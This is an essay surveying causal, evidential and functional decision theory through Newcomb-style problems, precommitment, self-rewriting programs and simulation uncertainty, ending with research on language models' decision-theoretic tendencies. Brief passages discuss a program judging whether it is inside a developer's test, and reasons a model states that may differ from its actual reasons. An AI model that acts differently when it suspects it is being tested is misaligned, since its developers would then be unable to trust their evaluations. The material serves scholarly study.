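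Schwarz asks what "depends" means in this definition. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it refers to what the agent can affect, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on a box's contents, which the agent does not control. He sees a reading that gives FDT the advantage in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. MacAskill similarly objects that winning in a class of problems nobody has defined is weak evidence for a theory.

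Greene offers an independent criterion, calling a problem "theory-extensional" if its rewards and punishments do not essentially refer to the theory the agent uses. Newcomb's problem meets this criterion, but the alphabetical game does not. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in the comments on MacAskill's essay, suggests using single-player games drawn as trees, which show the chance events, the agent's choices and what the agent knows at each point. Such a tree cannot represent a punishment for holding a theory, so every problem drawn this way is fair. However, the tree can include a predictor only if its forecast is treated as another point at which the agent makes the same choice, and a causal decision theorist will object to that. Greene's criterion does show that the predictor is not biased against CDT. It does not show that average winnings measure the rationality of an act,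 so the argument remains where Lewis left it.

FDT's recommendation also depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT would treat the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this makes FDT much less appealing, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Several commenters replied that two-boxing is plainly right here, since an English person who one-boxed would still be English and find box B empty.

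In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Brian Weatherson (2024) attacks the argument from wealth. In his game, the agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon has predicted the agent's strategy but has not seen the coin. It hears the word and guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
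| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, EDT recommends Down. If the agent were going to say Down, the demon would have predicted it and the agent would get 44. If the agent were going to say Up, the demon would guess at random and the agent would get 34 on average. But the EDT agent's answers reveal how the coin landed, so it gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A version of CDT proposed by Dmitri Gallow recommends Up both times, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and the agent averages 127.

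The argument from wealth therefore favours EDT in Newcomb's problem and Gallow's theory in this one. Weatherson adds that the second result depends on the payoff of 400, which is irrelevant to the choice after tails, the only choice on which the two theories disagree. If that payoff were below 60, the argument would favour EDT instead. He concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot coherently use the argument, but he exempts theories like FDT. The exemption is reasonable, because an agent that compared whole policies would also say Up both times and earn 127. Weatherson thinks there are better objections to such theories, especially in cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

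### Leaving $1,000 for nothing

Schwarz discusses a case in which box B is a normal box, visibly empty, and nothing the agent does can affect its contents. The natural answer in English to "What would happen if the agent took only that box?" is that the agent would get nothing. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that the agent would find a million. He accepts that with a highly reliable predictor there may be a "backtracking" reading, on which one imagines that the events leading up to the act were different too, but he does not think this is the natural reading, especially if the predictor has been wrong before.

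Schwarz makes the same objection about blackmail. Under FDT, a victim should refuse to pay even $1 to avoid ruin, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, and that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." By the same reasoning, an agent who sees that box B is empty can no longer affect whether it was filled.

Schwarz supposes "without loss of generality" that the box is empty, but it matters whether the agent sees an empty box or a full one. Under the full-box rule, which Yudkowsky and Soares use, an FDT agent takes the $1,000 beside an empty box, just as a CDT agent does. The objection holds only under the empty-box and either-way rules, where FDT recommends leaving with nothing. In stating the problem, Schwarz says only that the demon fills the box if it predicts one-boxing, which does not specify which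 rule the demon follows.

Under the full-box rule, he disagrees with FDT only about whether to take the $1,000 beside a visible million. He thinks leaving that $1,000 is irrational too, though he says of the blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### The bomb

MacAskill bases his main objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act that brings the most. An agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box violates this principle, but MacAskill tests the principle on a more extreme case.

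The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to take the right one; otherwise it left the left box empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it predicted the agent would take the right box and so put the bomb in the left one. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for the right box. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box, despite the bomb.

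Read this way, the case has the structure of the transparent problem under the empty-box rule. Seeing the bomb corresponds to seeing box B empty, taking the left box anyway corresponds to taking only the empty box, and the $100 corresponds to the $1,000 in box A. The predictor leaves out the bomb only for agents who would take the left box even if they saw a bomb in it.

Suppose the agent values avoiding this death at *D* dollars. A policy of taking the left box even with a bomb in it leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, so its expected cost is *D* ÷ 10²⁴. A policy of taking the right box on seeing a bomb costs $100 almost every time. The second policy is better in advance only if

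*D* > $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶,

which is about a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100.

One commenter objected that people are bad at judging tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The agent would then see a $1,000 fine in the left box and a $100 charge for the right one. FDT would still recommend the left box, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly as in the bomb case.

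Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees a left box with no bomb, the case corresponds to the full-box rule. An agent that would take a harmless left box, but finds a bomb there, knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake. It can take the right box, which the commenter notes is also the correct choice under UDT. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent sees the bomb.

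In that version, the agent cannot tell whether it is real or the simulation. The commenter argues that someone who cares only about themselves would still take the right box. If they are the simulation, the choice makes no difference to them, and if they are real, the left box kills them. UDT cannot represent this attitude because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considers this a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to make them selfish in this way.

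### Which beliefs should judge the choice?

Demski accepts that the agent should take the left box. He thinks we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem. Bomb specifies the predictor's error rate, which implies that agents willing to take the left box almost always find it harmless and save $100. He compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour and then complains that the bet was irrational. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. If MacAskill had described only the bomb and the $100 charge, with no predictor, it would be a radically different problem under FDT.

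The comparison with gambling is imperfect, because a gambler cannot withdraw the bet after losing, whereas the agent in Bomb has yet to choose a box. A further comment addresses this difference with a bet on a coin toss. The player wins $2 or loses $1, but the predictor offering the bet pays out only if it expects that the player would have paid after losing. Guaranteed Payoffs requires a player who has lost to keep the dollar. The predictor can foresee this, so people who follow the principle never collect their winnings and miss a bet worth 50 cents on average. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the principle by paying the driver once safe, so anyone who thinks a purely selfish traveller should pay must reject it.

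MacAskill had already objected to Demski's standard, which he knew from comments on a draft. Suppose someone thought they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found they prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado is the better choice by their earlier beliefs, yet they should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the earlier beliefs should be used to evaluate whole policies, and that the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answers the example, because nobody prepared the sandwiches based on a prediction of how the person would respond to the tasting, so following the best policy and acting on the new information lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices in Bomb, because the predictor acted on a prediction of what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

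MacAskill also notes that the FDT paper never states this standard, and Demski agrees that it should have included a simple setting in which the claim that FDT does best was precise. The standard requires a starting point, which a thought experiment can supply by giving the predictor's error rate, but someone outside a thought experiment has to decide which of their earlier beliefs count. Taking the left box is the better policy if they start from their beliefs before the prediction, but they should pay the $100 if they start from those they hold after reading the note.

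## Can an agent that follows causal decision theory, human or AI, secure the million in advance?

An agent that follows CDT can secure the million by binding itself to one-box before the predictor examines it, which decision theorists call precommitment. The predictor will expect the bound agent to one-box and will fill box B. CDT allows the agent to precommit because doing so is a cause of the box being filled, even though CDT tells an unbound agent facing a full box to take the extra $1,000 as well.

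The agent could secure the million by agreeing in advance to pay a friend $1,001 if it ever takes both boxes after seeing box B full. Taking box A would then gain $1,000 and cost $1,001, so a CDT agent would leave it, and a predictor that knows about the contract can foresee this and fill box B. The agent can still take the $1,000 if box B is empty.

The contract's value depends on when the agent signs it. An agent with the contract can expect $990,010 under the full-box rule with a 99% accurate predictor, compared with $11,000 for an agent without it.

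| When the agent signs | Gain from signing, according to CDT |
|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | $979,010 |
| After the examination, before looking at box B | −$10 |
| After seeing that box B is full | −$1,000 |
| After seeing that box B is empty | $0 |

Once the examination is over, the contract can no longer affect the prediction. A predictor that examined an unbound CDT agent fills box B by mistake one time in a hundred, and the contract would then make the agent give up $1,000, an average loss of $10. So the agent would pay almost $979,010 for the contract on Monday but refuse it for free on Wednesday, although it wants money just as much on both days.

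To influence the prediction, the agent must commit before the predictor gathers its evidence, which may be very early. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No contract that the agent signs during its lifetime can influence that prediction, so CDT never recommends signing one.

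Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the case of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. A CDT agent would eagerly precommit to one-boxing before the prediction, because that makes the million more likely. It would refuse to precommit to not smoking, even before the cancer spreads, because that would not improve its chance of survival. CDT therefore treats the two cases differently in advance, although it treats them alike at the moment of choice.

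### An agent that rewrites itself

A program that can edit its own code does not need a contract for each predictor, because it can replace its decision procedure. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works out what such a program would become if it followed CDT. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

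A CDT program learns that someone will copy it and that it will then play against its copy. Under CDT, it should rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it should leave its code alone, because the copy is now a separate program that the change would not affect, and cooperating would only help the opponent. Both programs reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

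In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself today will adopt a rule that accounts for how the rewrite affects all later predictions. It will one-box if the predictor examines it tomorrow, but will still two-box if the predictor examined it yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the same conclusion to a 2008 paper by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius.

The exception for old predictions is a serious weakness in a program, because somebody may have kept its original code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who has a copy of that code and a virus that would cost the program and the blackmailer $150 million each. The program can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the blackmailer will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. Before the blackmailer decides, the program can rewrite itself to refuse payment. The blackmailer knows this and studies the original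 code to predict whether the program will do so.

Rewriting itself would protect the program, since the blackmailer would foresee the change. But by CDT's reasoning, what the blackmailer finds in the old code does not depend on what the program does now. If the old code shows that the program refuses to pay, it is safe anyway, and if the code shows that it pays, the blackmailer will release the virus and paying will be cheaper than refusing. The program therefore leaves itself unchanged and gets blackmailed. If it is certain that the blackmailer's copy also declines the change, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

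In a transparent Newcomb problem set up the same way, the predictor keeps the agent's original code and uses it to work out whether the agent will later bind itself to leave the $1,000. A CDT agent sees no benefit in binding itself, so box B stays empty. Soares and Fallenstein also consider a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy before taking observations into account. This version refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays the blackmailer who has the old code. They conclude that developers cannot leave a CDT system to repair its own decision theory, because the system would keep this flaw.

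### Should a correct theory endorse its own use?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT's advice to replace itself counts heavily against it. They argue that if precommitting to an act is rational, predictably behaving as though one had precommitted should be rational too. Actual precommitments take foresight, may cost money and are useless when a problem arises without warning. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess in a 2004 paper and James Joyce in conversation, accept the inconsistency and consider it rational.

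A causalist can reasonably defend this. The agent can affect different things on Monday than on Wednesday, so CDT's advice changes. And no theory can endorse itself in every environment, since someone might reward people for abandoning it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and claim only that, as far as they know, FDT endorses itself in fair problems. The argument therefore depends on a notion of fairness that they have not managed to define.

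In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill offers causal decision theorists a "global" CDT, which applies the same causal standard to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else that can be evaluated. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can recognise cooperative people and offer them better opportunities. Likewise, taking the $1,000 may be the right act even though someone who would leave it is the right sort of person to be. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because one verdict is about an act and the other is about a kind of person.

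This explains why a causal decision theorist can wish to be a one-boxer, but global CDT's advice still changes over time. After the examination, a disposition to leave the $1,000 has no further good effects in this problem, so global CDT no longer recommends having it. An agent that could drop the disposition then should do so. A good predictor would foresee this, so the disposition gets the agent the million only if it is hard to lose.

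Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes binding from deciding. Many one-boxers in his undergraduate class argued that committing to one-boxing makes the million likely, and agreed that the argument also applies to transparent boxes. He accepts that an agent who knows about the problem in advance should bind itself if it can. But he thinks such an agent does not later decide to one-box, because it has turned its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing without ever rationally choosing to. The contract above differs from this kind of binding because it leaves the agent free to choose and gives it a causal reason to leave the $1,000.

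Other theories tell an agent that never bound itself to act as if it had. One is cohesive decision theory, which the philosopher Christopher Meacham discussed in 2010. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that it agrees with EDT and FDT in Newcomb's problem. The theory also recommends leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem, since an agent binding itself before the prediction would commit to leaving it.

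A person could also follow this advice without calling it a theory of rational choice. They could resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to bind themselves to do, and regard leaving the $1,000 as staying loyal to their earlier self, even if they agree with CDT that leaving it is irrational. This makes one-boxing easier to understand, but only if people can make resolutions that hold when $1,000 is in front of them. It also leaves open which earlier self should count, which can matter when the predictor uses a DNA sample.

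### Newcomb's Revenge

An agent could bind itself to one-box before knowing whether it will ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz thinks that nobody can say whether this is worth doing without knowing more about the world. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, box A again contains $1,000 and box B is opaque. A demon has worked out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It puts $1,000,000 in box B if the agent would two-box there, and nothing if the agent would one-box.

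Everyone should take both boxes in this new case, as Schwarz confirms in reply to a reader. An agent who would one-box in the original problem then gets $1,000, and one who would two-box gets $1,001,000. If the demons make no mistakes, someone who faces each problem once gets a total of $1,001,000 as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer. One-boxing pays more overall only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the cases.

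FDT's defenders can say that the Revenge is unfair by their definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that both demons reward a disposition, so the cases look completely analogous. An agent in the original problem can earn the million by how it handles that problem, while an agent in the Revenge cannot. But this difference is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to bind themselves for life, because only how common each kind of demon is matters to them.

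One of Schwarz's readers argued that the frequencies are very unequal, because people often extend trust or power to others after judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, and hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. Schwarz answered that this might be right if people cared only about money or years in prison, but they also care about integrity, reputation and each other. An agent with such concerns may have ordinary causal reasons to keep its word.

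### An agent that might be the simulation

A CDT agent can also get the million without binding itself if the predictor works by simulation and the agent is unsure whether it is the simulated copy. An agent that sees a full box B may be the copy, whose choice decides whether the predictor fills the real box.

Let *q* be the agent's probability that it is the copy. Assume that the copy cares about how much money the real agent gets, and expects the real agent to one-box on seeing box B full and two-box on seeing it empty. If the agent is the copy, one-boxing gets the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If the agent is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

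*q* × $999,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000,

which means when *q* is above 0.1%. If the predictor does the opposite of what the rule requires 1% of the time, the gain from the copy's one-boxing falls to $979,020 and the threshold rises only to about 0.102%.

The agent's actual probability could be far higher than this. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called Generalised Thirding, under which the agent divides its probability according to how many instances of itself it expects in each position. One copy always sees a full box. If the agent expects to two-box, the real agent sees a full box only one time in a hundred, so the probability of being the copy is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 99%. If it expects to one-box, the real agent sees one 99 times in a hundred, so the probability is 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50%. An agent that plans to take both boxes and sees the million should therefore conclude that it is almost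 certainly inside the predictor's simulation.

Cooper and colleagues do the corresponding calculation for the opaque problem. If the agent has a one-half chance of being the simulation, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. They also consider a predictor that simulates the agent only half the time and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes it 75% accurate. The agent's chance of being the simulation is then a quarter or a third, depending on which of two rival rules it uses, and either is easily enough to favor one-boxing.

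The choices this reasoning leads to depend on the filling rule. Under the full-box rule, an agent that sees an empty box knows that it is itself real and takes the $1,000. Under the empty-box rule, it takes both boxes when box B is full and leaves the $1,000 when box B is empty. FDT recommends the same choices. Under the either-way rule, an agent that expects to two-box in both cases has no reason to change, just like an FDT agent that chooses one response at a time. The formal results have the same limitation. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT permits the policies that look best in advance, but it may also permit worse ones.

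The assumptions are substantial. A predictor that knows only that the agent follows CDT does not have to run a copy, so there may be no copy for the agent to mistake itself for. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with an accurate prediction that behaves just as the agent does, but a causal decision theorist could reasonably refuse to. A purely selfish copy would also have no reason to enrich the real agent. This explanation still differs from FDT's, because the agent thinks that it controls either the prediction or the real choice, never both.

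### Programs that others can run

Nobody can simulate a person well enough to act as the predictor in this game, but a developer or trading partner with a copy of a program can simulate that program. They can give it an input that shows box B full, see what it does, and fill the real box only if it one-boxes. If the program's answers vary at random, they can run it many times and estimate how often it one-boxes. This is the full-box rule, and it works as long as the test reproduces the instructions, memory and tools that the program will have later. A program that is often tested this way might well assign a probability of more than 0.1% to being in a test.

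Even a rough prediction would be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict it with 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, in the transparent problem with the full-box rule, an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box would average $900,100, compared with $101,000 for an agent that would two-box.

Schwarz would still not build an FDT agent. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because it doesn't want the twin to serve a longer prison sentence, and if it is also proud enough, it refuses blackmail because it would rather suffer than submit. He concedes that it would still two-box in the transparent problem, but says that this situation practically never arises. That claim is more convincing for people than for programs that others can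 copy. An engineer who expected the agent to face predictors like the one in the transparent problem could extend Schwarz's method by making the agent dislike taking box A when the other box is full, strongly enough to outweigh the $1,000. The agent would then one-box for causal reasons, much like an agent with the contract.

MacAskill treats what to code into an AI and which acts are rational as separate questions. He expects the answer to the first to be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the world the AI will face and its computing power. Developers may not choose a decision theory explicitly. Language models learn ways of reasoning about these problems from their training, and researchers have begun to measure them.

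In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as *DTBench*. It contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to one-box. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post about models available in early 2026, summarizes the 2024 finding that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to one-box. The models tested in the post one-boxed in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the lesion case, both of which FDT also recommends.

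An informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, also found that every model chose one box. None cited FDT by name, but some reasoned along similar lines to FDT, and others explicitly preferred EDT. The post warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

One-boxing in the opaque problem is little evidence of what an agent would do in the transparent one, where EDT joins CDT in taking both boxes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a *DTBench* question about whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before she plays the transparent game, but this tests the model's understanding, not its own preference. Cooper reviewed the questions about attitudes on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. After some questions with confounding features were excluded, 17 remained, and only two of them distinguished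 ordinary EDT from theories that ignore observations when choosing a policy. A predictor therefore cannot tell from a high score for agreement with EDT whether the model would leave a visible $1,000.

Some newer models state a preference that would apply to the transparent problem. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an August 2026 report, found that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. But a predictor using the full-box rule needs to know what the model does when it sees the million, and a model that endorses FDT in conversation might act differently when working as an agent.

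Evidence about behaviour comes mostly from games between models. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. When the other player's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves, so the correlation mattered more than the shared identity. EDT and FDT take this kind of correlation into account, but cooperation in such games could have other causes, and the models differed considerably from one another.

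The August 2026 report also shows that training can change these tendencies. The researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to each version, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. If half of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer averages about −0.07 and a defecting one about 1.07. Scoring each answer with the others held fixed rewards the act that CDT recommends, so training reinforced defection, even though the answers would have earned 1 point each if all 16 had cooperated and nothing if all had defected.

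After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers chose a simplified setting to make the effect easy to detect, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train released models on such games directly. But they expect that more general training with several agents could push models the same way, though perhaps much more weakly.
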